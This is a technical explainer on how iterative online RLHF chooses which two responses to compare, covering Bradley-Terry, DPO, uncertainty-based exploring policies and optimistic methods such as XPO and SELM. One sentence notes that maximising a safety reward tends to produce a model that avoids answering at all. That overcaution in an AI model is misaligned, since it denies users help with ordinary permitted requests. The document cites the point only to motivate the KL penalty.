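# Pairing an exploiting response with an exploring response in iterative online RLHF

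## Why the choice of the two responses matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. In each round of iterative online RLHF, the current model writes pairs of responses, a judge picks the better one in each pair, and the developers retrain the model on those choices before the next round. A pairing rule determines where the two responses come from. Both may come from the newest model, or one may come from an older model or from a variant built to write responses the newest model seldom writes. A label costs the same under any rule, but some labels are far more useful for training than others.

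RLHF relies on comparisons because, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow*, raters often struggle to give accurate absolute ratings but can more easily choose between two options. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the chosen response need not be good. The rater only preferred it to the other response, and both may be wrong.

### One round of the loop

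Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before any preference training, usually a checkpoint fine-tuned on example answers. In the formulation of Dong and colleagues, one round runs like this:

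1. Use all the comparisons so far to settle on two policies, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$.
2. Sample a batch of prompts, and for each prompt draw one response from $\pi^1$ and one from $\pi^2$.
3. Ask the judge which of the two is better.
4. Add the labelled pairs to the dataset and go back to step 1.

They ran three such rounds, with 20,000 prompts in each, on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Human labels were beyond their budget, so they used a proxy reward model, a learned model that scores responses in place of a person. Large companies have paid people to judge responses. According to Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic and Meta typically repeated the cycle weekly, giving each new model to crowdworkers. Lambert describes a vendor contract of about $500,000, which he considers small, with labels delivered in weekly batches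 over six weeks. He writes that the balance of human and AI labels used for the latest models is unknown.

The alternative is to work offline, collecting the comparisons once and never asking the judge again. But training moves the model away from the text the judge evaluated. Dong and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic's early work, where the ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the original model's averaged more than $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. A dataset sampled from the original model will contain almost nothing like such responses. Coverage is the technical term for how well the collected comparisons span the response differences needed to judge a given policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives the statistical argument for going online. The first batch of labels already holds some information about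 the best policy, so the updated policy samples from a more useful region, which makes the next batch more informative, and so on. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the iterative version won 31.3% of comparisons on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2 (after a correction for length), against 22.5% for the offline version. This result supports collecting new comparisons during training, but it doesn't show which responses to compare.

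### From labels to a new policy

Turning labels into a policy takes an assumption about how the judge decides. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

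The quantity inside the brackets is the reward gap. With a gap of 0, each response is equally likely to win. The better response wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and 99.3% of the time with a gap of 5. Real preferences need not fit this Bradley-Terry model. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of rewards can reproduce. For that reason, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also analyses a more general model without any hidden reward. Dong and colleagues defend Bradley-Terry as a useful approximation, and the arguments about pairing mostly assume it.

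Given the model, fitting a reward is ordinary statistics. Write $y_w$ for the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ for the loser. The maximum-likelihood reward is the function that makes the observed labels most probable, which is to say the one that minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A policy that simply chased this reward would go wrong. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward for safety, whose maximiser tends to avoid answering at all. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the reference policy, and look for the policy that maximises

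$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that $\pi$ produces, and $\beta$ sets the price. This objective has an exact solution, the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big).$$

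For a single prompt $x$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

$Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, which puts it out of reach in practice. Early RLHF systems got around this with a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), that pushed the model towards high values of the fitted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter way. Taking logarithms of the solution above and rearranging gives

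$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Putting the remainder into the maximum-likelihood loss, with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stood, yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

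The ratio $\rho(y)$ is how many times more likely a response has become since preference training began. Each training step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, by more when the model currently ranks the pair incorrectly. In place of a separate reward model, the policy encodes an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which anyone with both the policy and the reference model can compute.

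In each round, running DPO on all the pairs collected so far produces the exploiting policy, which is the best one according to that data. Xiong and colleagues keep $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ fixed across rounds. Some other designs replace it each round with the previous round's model, so the penalty limits the change in each round but not the total change over all rounds, and the reward eventually dominates.

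### A label measures a difference

In the bandit problem, the textbook version of learning by trial, a gambler learns about slot machine C by pulling its arm and seeing what it pays. With preference feedback, a judge who prefers response C to response A reveals something about the difference $r(C) - r(A)$, but not the value of $r(C)$ itself.

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, so no number of labels could detect the constant. Rafailov and colleagues show that the constant does not change the optimal policy either, so it need not be learned. However, the optimal policy depends on the reward differences between all the responses, and each label gives information only about the difference between the two responses in its pair.

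Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, that are equally likely under the reference policy, and $\beta = 1$. The judge has compared A with B so often that the developers know A's reward is exactly 1 higher than B's, so the optimal policy should produce A about 2.7 times as often as B. But they know nothing about C's reward. If it is 3 higher than A's, the optimal policy gives C 94% of the probability. If it is 3 lower, C gets under 4%. More comparisons of A with B would not help distinguish these two cases, but ten comparisons of C with A probably would be enough.

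The example treats each response's reward as a separate unknown. Real reward models generalise, so a label on A and B can also shift the estimate for C if C shares features with either of them, such as citing sources or running long. The label only gives information about the effects of features on which A and B differ, because the features they share cancel, just as $Z(x)$ did.

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) treat the responses to a prompt as points in a graph, with a line for each pair that could be compared. Responses connected by a chain of comparisons can be ranked by adding up the gaps along the chain, though the errors add up too. Responses in separate pieces of the graph cannot be ranked against each other. They argue for choosing pairs carefully because responses are cheap to generate but human labels are expensive. Recent systems generate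 many responses per prompt. *AERO* (2026), for example, draws 20 from the latest policy, which gives 190 possible pairs, before training with the DPO loss. It uses its expensive judge only for prompts on which its ensemble of reward models disagrees.

A partner response can also be too weak. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, point out that if one response in the pair nearly always loses, the label carries little information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response wins 993 times in a thousand when the reward gap is 5 and 998 times when it is 6, so it takes a great many labels to tell the two gaps apart. Yet with $\beta$ at 0.1, that one unit of reward changes the odds in the optimal policy by a factor of 22,000.

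### Why two draws from one policy grow alike

The simplest pairing rule takes both responses from the current policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version: sample several candidates for each prompt, pick pairs among them at random, have a model label the pairs, and update with DPO. At the start this produces varied pairs, since the reference policy spreads its probability widely. Varied pairs become harder to get as training succeeds, because the formula for the optimal policy divides rewards by $\beta$, and a small $\beta$ magnifies the differences between them. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1.

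Slocum and colleagues calculate how RLHF amplifies a mild preference. If 80% of raters prefer one of two responses, the odds among raters are 4 to 1. When the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy raises those odds to the tenth power, about a million to one, and so produces the preferred response 99.9999% of the time. Two independent draws would then differ about twice in a million tries. A real model has far more than two possible responses and never quite reaches its optimum, so its draws seldom match word for word, but they are similar in substance. When the researchers asked a DPO-trained model for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, both of the samples they print feature a Dr. Amelia and her father.

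In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a loop where the model judges its own responses and trains on its highest-scoring one against its lowest. Over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the quality gap between winners and losers, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two grew steadily more similar. This weakens DPO's training signal. The direction of a DPO update is the gradient of the winner's log-probability minus the gradient of the loser's. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations, so the update goes to zero as the representations converge.

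The choice of responses matters when the policy has settled on A even though C is better. If the policy almost never produces C, no comparison can correct the mistake. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Oh and colleagues found that, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, random pairs from the current policy achieved about the same win rate as pairs picked by an uncertainty-based method. They attribute this to the variety that remains in modern models' responses. But both methods drew every response from the same policy, so the result does not show whether using a second response from another source would have helped.

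### Five pairing rules

Xiong and colleagues call the choice of the two sampling policies the "main technical challenge" of the online setting. They pair the exploiting policy with an exploring policy, chosen so that the difference between the two is as uncertain as possible given the data so far. Li and Yan use optimism, which means treating uncertain responses as if they were as good as the data still allow, and they compare each round's optimistic policy with the previous round's. Wu and colleagues draw the second response from the reference model in every round and argue that deliberate exploration is unnecessary. The PILAF method tilts the two responses in opposite directions. According to Han and colleagues, this is meant to make the gradient of the preference loss point the same way as the gradient of the true objective. Dong and colleagues draw several responses from the exploiting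 policy and pair the best with the worst.

These rules for choosing the two responses differ in how far a label on each pair narrows down the optimal policy. They also differ in the training data they accumulate, because the labeled pairs are the next round's training examples, and under DPO the model learns to write the losing response in each pair less often.

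## Pairing the best current policy with one chosen for uncertainty

Xiong and colleagues pair an exploiting policy, which they call the main agent, with an exploring policy, which they call the enhancer. The developers will eventually keep the main agent, while the enhancer only has to generate responses that make the comparison informative. Xiong and colleagues call the whole procedure Online GSHF, for Gibbs sampling from human feedback.

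### Choosing the exploring policy

To measure uncertainty, Xiong and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$r(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle.$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers that describe the response, such as its length or whether it cites sources, and $\theta$ holds the weight of each feature. The developers know the features in advance, so the labels only have to reveal the weights. A label bears only on the difference between the two feature lists, $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$. The differences in all past pairs go into one covariance matrix,

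$$V = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{past pairs}} z z^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that makes $V$ invertible. $V$ is large along directions in which past pairs often differed and small along directions in which they hardly differed. The uncertainty of a new comparison is the elliptical norm of its feature difference, $\|z\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}$.

This norm limits how much two sets of weights that both fit the old labels fairly well can disagree about the reward gap in a new pair. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, their disagreement is at most $\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$ times their total disagreement on the old pairs (the square root of the summed squares, with a small term for $\lambda$). If the norm is small, all reward functions that fit the old labels predict nearly the same gap for the new pair, so labeling it would add little information.

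Each round then runs as follows:

1. Fit the weights to all labels by maximum likelihood. The exploiting policy $\pi^1$ is the optimal policy for this fitted reward.
2. For any candidate partner $\pi$, work out its average features $\phi(x,\pi)$ and the information it offers, $\Gamma(\pi) = w\,\|\phi(x,\pi) - \phi(x,\pi^1)\|_{V^{-1}}$, averaged over the round's prompts. The factor $w$ is the width of the confidence region around the fitted weights.
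3. Discard every candidate for which $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^1)$ is greater than $\Gamma(\pi)$.
4. Among the rest, take the candidate with the largest $\Gamma$ as the exploring policy $\pi^2$.
5. Draw one response from each policy for every prompt, collect the labels and update $V$.

Step 3 lets the exploring policy differ from the exploiting policy only as much as the information justifies. The exploiting policy always passes because both sides of the inequality are zero, so step 4 always has at least one candidate. As labels accumulate, $\Gamma$ shrinks for every candidate and the two policies move closer together.

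### An example with two features

Suppose that responses differ only in whether they cite sources and whether they include a worked example. The developers have 99 labels on pairs that differed only in citing sources, and none on pairs that differed in worked examples. With $\lambda = 1$, the matrix $V$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. A unit difference in sources has a norm of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, and a unit difference in worked examples has a norm of 1.

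Let the fitted weight be 2 for sources and 0 for worked examples, with $\beta = 1$ and $w = 3$. The data then place the true weight of sources between 1.7 and 2.3, but that of worked examples anywhere between −3 and 3. Say the exploiting policy cites sources 90% of the time and gives a worked example 10% of the time. Consider two partners that each change one of these habits completely and leave the other alone:

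| Partner | Distance, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Information, $\Gamma$ | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cites sources | 2.3 | 0.27 | 1.8 |
| Always gives a worked example | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0 |

Both partners are equally far from the exploiting policy. The partner that never cites sources fails the test in step 3, so the rule picks the one that always gives a worked example. A rule that maximised the fitted reward gap would instead pick the partner that never cites sources. Those pairs would have a clear winner, since a response with sources beats one without them 88% of the time, but the developers already know this.

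One label on a pair that differs in worked examples cuts the uncertainty in that direction from 1 to 0.71, while one more label on a pair that differs in sources cuts the uncertainty in that direction only from 0.1 to 0.0995. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning more generally, obtains the same norm from optimal experiment design, the branch of statistics that studies how to choose the measurements that reduce uncertainty most.

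The KL limit also keeps the rule from exploring hopeless directions. Suppose the fitted weight of worked examples were −5 instead of 0, with the same margin of 3. Even the most favourable weight consistent with the data, −2, would then penalize worked examples. The exploiting policy would almost never write one, so a partner that always did would be at a KL distance of 7.2 from it, far more than the 3 units of information available. The limit would let the exploring policy write worked examples at most about 4% of the time.

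### Why the optimal policy passes the test

The proof that the rule works depends on $\pi^*$ being among the candidates that remain after step 3. Xiong and colleagues show that, with high probability, it remains in every round.

With high probability, the true weights lie inside the confidence region. The true and fitted rewards can then disagree about the gap between $\pi^*$ and $\pi^1$ by at most $\Gamma(\pi^*)$. Under the fitted reward, $\pi^1$ is optimal, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^1$. Putting these two facts together gives

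$$0 \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^1) \;\le\; \Gamma(\pi^*) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi^1).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true reward. The right-hand side therefore cannot be negative, which is the condition in step 3. Intuitively, $\pi^*$ can be far from the current policy only in directions where the data leave uncertainty, because if the labels had already shown that a direction was good, the exploiting policy would have moved in that direction.

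The same line bounds the exploiting policy's shortfall by $\Gamma(\pi^*)$, which is at most $\Gamma(\pi^2)$ because the exploring policy has the largest $\Gamma$ of all the survivors. So the exploiting policy can have a large shortfall only in a round where the judge is about to label very informative pairs. There cannot be many such rounds, because a label with feature difference $z$ multiplies the determinant of $V$ by $1 + \|z\|^2_{V^{-1}}$, and bounded features limit how fast the determinant can grow. In the two-feature example, a label on worked examples doubles the determinant, while a label on sources raises it by 1%.

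From this, Xiong and colleagues derive their main theorem for this design. To get within about $\varepsilon$ of the optimal policy's value, it is enough to collect

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

labels, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. With high probability, at least one round's exploiting policy is then that good, and the developers find it with a validation set. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many labels. The count depends on the number of reward features and not on the size of the language model, which Xiong and colleagues see as an advantage of learning a reward at all, since a reward for politeness, say, can be much simpler than a model that writes politely.

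The theorem needs no assumption about earlier data. In the simpler variant of the algorithm, which uses the reference model as the partner, the offline dataset must already cover the difference between that model and $\pi^*$. This is a strong requirement, since even related models can have very different output distributions. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports an average KL divergence of 456 between two chat models from Google's Gemma family, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters.

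The bound is a worst case, and its constants are large. The factor $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic curve at the edge of the permitted rewards, and it appears because comparisons with a near-certain winner carry little information. $1/\gamma^2$ is about 26 if the weight vector's length is capped at 1, and about 23,000 if it is capped at 5. The proof also requires the number of rounds $T$ to exceed $d \log T$, which for 100 features means about 650 rounds, whereas Xiong and colleagues ran three in their experiments. The theorem gives a good reason to compare in uncertain directions, but we can't use it to predict how many labels a real project will need.

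### Whose mistakes count

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) divides pairing rules into symmetric ones, which draw both responses from the same policy, and non-symmetric ones, which draw them from two different policies. Symmetric rules explore only through the policy's own randomness, which *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls passive exploration. Wu, Thareja and colleagues cite a proof by Xie and colleagues that symmetric sampling can leave a permanent gap between the learned policy and the optimal one.

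Xiong and colleagues chose a non-symmetric design for the freedom it gives them. Their theorem counts only the exploiting policy's shortfall, so the exploring policy can write poor responses without penalty as long as the comparisons are useful. This is reasonable when the judges are paid raters, who lose nothing by reading a bad answer, but harder to defend when they are real users who came with a question. In the example above, if worked examples actually lower the reward by 3, every user in that round gets one response that is worse by 2.7 on average.

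The KL limit offers these users some protection. Under the fitted reward, the exploring policy falls short of the exploiting one by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^2\|\pi^1)$, which step 3 caps at $\Gamma(\pi^2)$. Errors in the fitted reward can add another $\Gamma(\pi^2)$. The exploiting policy can itself be up to $\Gamma(\pi^2)$ below the optimum, so the exploring policy is at most $3\Gamma(\pi^2)$ below it. In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues add up both policies' shortfalls in a version with one label per round. The total over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $d\sqrt{T}$, so the average per round falls towards zero, but the guarantee is weakest for users in the early rounds.

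Wu, Thareja and colleagues count the exploring policy's shortfall directly. Their exploring policy has an explicit formula,

$$\pi^2(y\mid x) \propto \pi^1(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(b(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where the bonus $b$ is larger for responses whose reward is more uncertain relative to the exploiting policy. Their paper is mainly about raters who randomly flip some labels to protect their privacy, but the case without flipping follows from it. There, the exploring policy's total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by 10 but $\log T$ by only 1.5. The bound is also proportional to $1/\beta$, though, so a small KL weight makes it worse. Wu, Thareja and colleagues say that algorithms of this kind are often computationally intractable, and they tested only their offline method. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends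 uncertainty bonuses to penalties other than the KL divergence, but with the current policy and its predecessor as the pair.

### Judges with circular preferences

Everything so far assumes that the judge's choices come from a hidden reward. Ye and colleagues drop this assumption and learn a preference function $P(x,y_1,y_2)$, the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$. Three responses can then beat one another in a circle, with none of them best, so Ye and colleagues need a new definition of the optimal policy.

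This approach treats the problem as a game between two policies. Each policy's objective is its probability of winning the comparison, minus the usual KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference policy. The solution is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can do better by changing alone. Because the game is symmetric, both sides play the same policy at equilibrium. When the three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and each beats the next in the cycle with the same probability, the equilibrium policy gives each response a probability of one third. If the KL penalty is negligible, no opponent can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

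The pairing rule carries over with two changes. The exploiting policy is now the Nash equilibrium for the fitted preference function. The exploring policy maximises a ratio that replaces the elliptical norm:

$$\sup_{P}\; \frac{\text{disagreement between } P \text{ and the fitted function on the new pair of policies}}{\text{their disagreement on all past pairs}}.$$

With a linear reward and the Bradley-Terry model, this ratio is at most a constant times the elliptical norm. Ye and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one exploiting policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium value even against its strongest opponent. The number of rounds depends on how often a model that fits the earlier comparisons can still be wrong about new ones. In the basic version, the exploring policy has no guarantee of its own because it has no KL limit. With the optional limit that Ye and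 colleagues add, it also converges to the equilibrium.

Learning preferences directly seems to help on some tasks. A preference model picked the better response in 94.8% of reasoning comparisons, against 87.8% for a Bradley-Terry reward model trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same data. In chat the two were about equal. The full online method won 17.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while the best offline method won 9.4%. But that experiment replaced the exploring policy with the best of four samples from the exploiting one, so it did not test the uncertainty rule.

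### An exploring partner without a limit

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, AAAI 2026) comes closer to implementing the rule as written. Each round, its method, PbPO, pairs the policy from the end of the previous round, which Jia calls the reference policy, with an exploring policy that maximises the same elliptical norm. The reference policy is updated every round, so it is the best policy available when the round starts, not the original checkpoint.

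PbPO differs from Online GSHF in two main ways. The exploring policy has no KL limit, so nothing stops it from always writing the worked examples that the labels have already ruled out. The training step is also more cautious. It picks the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the previous one, across all reward functions that fit the labels reasonably well. PbPO maximizes reward without a KL penalty, so its target is not quite the $\pi^*$ of Xiong and colleagues. It needs a similar number of labels, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ times a constant that depends on the slope of the logistic curve. Jia also proves that the total shortfall of PbPO's main policy grows with $d$ and the number of rounds about as slowly as any algorithm's could. Like the main theorem of Xiong and colleagues, this result leaves out the exploring policy's shortfall.

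GPT-4 labelled 300 rounds of 32 comparisons each. With Llama 2 7B, PbPO averaged 57.1% over five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, compared with 50.8% for an online version of DPO and 48.4% for the model before preference training. With Qwen2 7B, PbPO scored 71.8% and online DPO 67.2%. Jia also tried PbPO without the exploring policy, drawing both responses from the reference policy. Performance levelled off at a lower score on all four benchmarks tested, which is direct evidence that the exploring policy helps. However, removing the cautious training step lowered performance more, so the exploring policy probably accounts for the smaller part of PbPO's lead.

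The theory can't explain a gain at this scale. Jia's reward model is a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so the linear assumption holds by construction. But Llama 2 7B produces 4,096 features, so $d^2$ is about 17 million, far more than the 9,600 comparisons used in the whole experiment. If the elliptical norm helped, it was presumably because far fewer directions mattered.

### Measuring uncertainty in a neural network

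Xiong and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to the uncertainty rule, which is that the elliptical norm needs fixed features and a linear reward. A neural network learns its features as it trains, and its uncertainty has no closed form. They call estimating this uncertainty an open problem, and in their larger experiment they used the best of eight samples from the exploiting policy in place of a response from the exploring one. Their good results therefore support online training more than they support the uncertainty rule.

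One reply, used in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), is to freeze the language model inside a trained reward model and estimate uncertainty only for the small final part, which has about 512 parameters. The method uses the Laplace approximation, which puts a bell curve around the trained parameters that is wide where changing them barely affects the loss. For a linear final layer with Bradley-Terry labels, this gives almost the same matrix as $V$, except that pairs with larger reward gaps count for less. The weight is 0.25 for a gap of 0 and 0.007 for a gap of 5. The method takes little compute and doesn't change how the reward model trains, but it can't detect uncertainty about features that the frozen part never learned to represent.

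Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) attached an ensemble of small networks to one shared language model and used their disagreement to choose which responses to compare. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, they matched the performance of offline RLHF on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied the labels in place of human judges. The tenfold saving comes from several improvements combined, including updating the policy after every 64 labels and a small change to the training signal that stops performance from collapsing. Still, the result is much more encouraging than that of Oh and colleagues, who found no advantage over random pairs.

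Asghari and colleagues choose among responses the current policy has already written. The theory of Xiong and colleagues requires a search over all policies, which an ensemble doesn't make easier. If the current policy never writes worked examples, an accurate estimate of their uncertainty will not produce one. Li and Yan avoid the estimate by building optimism into the reward fit.

An ensemble also lacks the guarantee behind $w$. The proof that $\pi^*$ survives step 3 requires a confidence region that contains the true weights, but networks trained on the same labels can agree and all be wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a common framework for comparing such methods on both how accurately they rank responses and how well their confidence bounds match the judge's true preference probabilities.

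Choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome may not be the best way to use even a good estimate of uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used an ensemble to choose pairs from the responses of 30 open models. It tested InfoMax, which picks the most uncertain pair regardless of the quality of the responses, and DeltaUCB, which picks the pair whose reward gap could be largest given the data. DeltaUCB and a related randomised rule produced better fine-tuned models and reward models overall than InfoMax and the other existing methods tested.

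The two-feature example shows how such rules can differ. A rule based on the largest plausible gap, given the confidence intervals for the two weights, would also start with worked examples, because their gap could be as large as 3, compared with 2.3 for sources. After two labels that cancelled each other out, the largest plausible gap for worked examples would fall to 1.7, and the rule would switch to sources. The uncertainty rule would keep comparing worked examples until it had about 99 labels on them, even if they turned out not to affect the reward.

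## What an optimistic policy should be compared with

Optimism is a way to explore without the estimates that the uncertainty rule needs. The developers change the training loss to favor, among the rewards that fit the labels about equally well, one under which some policy would do very well. The policy trained for that reward explores without a separate exploration rule, because it writes responses that the labels have not yet shown to be bad. If those responses are as good as that reward rates them, the policy has improved, and otherwise the next labels should correct the mistake.

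Whether labels correct an inflated estimate depends on the pairing rule. A label lowers the estimate only if it compares the overrated response with one that the data have not yet ranked against it. Under optimism, a single policy both exploits and explores, so the remaining choice is what to compare it with.

### Putting optimism into the loss

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) show how long a policy can miss a better response when it explores only through its own randomness. Their example has one prompt and two responses, with rewards of 1 and ½. With $\beta = 0.01$, the reference policy can write the better response as rarely as four times in a million. Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, so until it produces the better one, every label compares the worse response with itself. When it starts from a reference policy with that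 four-in-a-million rate, it has a 37% chance of never producing the better response in 134,000 rounds.

Three groups independently proposed a remedy in May 2024. Xie and colleagues called theirs XPO. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, introduced VPO, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, introduced SELM. All three add a bonus to the loss. Let $\ell(r)$ be the maximum-likelihood loss of a reward $r$, and let $J^*(r)$ be the highest value of the objective $J$ that any policy could reach if $r$ were the true reward. The optimistic reward minimises

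$$\ell(r) - \alpha\,J^*(r),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

As it stands, this bonus does nothing, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how well the rewards fit the labels. Training could therefore raise $J^*(r)$ by any amount without changing the policy. Cen and colleagues fix this by choosing a calibration policy, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, and requiring the average reward of its responses to be zero. The bonus can then increase only if the reward makes some policy look better than the calibration policy.

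The calibration condition also makes the bonus easy to compute. For every response, the DPO identity gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, where $\pi$ is the optimal policy for $r$, and $J^*(r)$ is the average of $\beta \log Z$ over the prompts. Averaging the identity over responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ makes the left-hand side zero, which leaves

$$J^*(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

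Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does not change during training, the full loss is the DPO loss plus one term:

$$-\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big) \;+\; \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The new term lowers the probability of the calibration policy's responses, so the probability of other responses must rise. The DPO term penalizes raising it for responses that have lost comparisons, so the increase tends to go to responses that the labels give little information about.

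XPO and SELM use the reference policy for calibration. In Xie and colleagues' example, the developers choose only between the reference policy and the optimal policy. Labels that compare the worse response with itself fit both policies equally well, so even a tiny bonus selects the optimal policy, which produces the reference policy's usual response less often.

The bonus pushes the policy away from the reference policy and the KL penalty holds it close, but they don't contradict each other because they measure distance in opposite directions. The penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is large when the policy generates responses that the reference policy would almost never generate. The bonus rewards $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which is large when the policy has stopped generating the reference policy's usual responses.

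The earlier example with responses A, B and C, where C had no labels, shows why the choice of the second response in each pair matters. Suppose C's reward could be anywhere from 3 below A's to 3 above it. With A as the calibration response and $\beta = 1$, an optimistic policy treats C's reward as 3 above A's and generates C 94% of the time. If both responses in each pair come from this policy, 88% of the pairs compare C with itself. Pairing each draw with A instead would directly test the optimistic guess about C.

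### Where the three methods draw their pairs

The three methods have similar losses but different pairing rules, and for two of them, the rule in the experiments differs from the rule in the theory.

| Method | Responses the bonus makes less likely (theory) | Pair in the theory | Pair in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | Those of a fixed calibration policy | Two from the current policy | Two from the current policy (summarisation) |
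| XPO | Those of the reference policy | One from the current policy, one from the reference policy | Two from the current policy |
| SELM | Those of the reference policy | Close to XPO's | Best and worst of one new response and two stored ones |

Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can make exploration fail when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses. Their proof allows the second response to come from any fixed policy or from an even mixture of all policies so far. But in their language-model experiments, they drew both responses from the current policy, according to an appendix. They also set the bonus weight to 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third.

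SELM's experiments started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 comparisons, so each prompt came with a stored winner and a stored loser. The latest policy generated one new response, a small ranking model ranked all three, and the best and worst became the training pair. When the new response ranked second, the pair contained only the stored responses.
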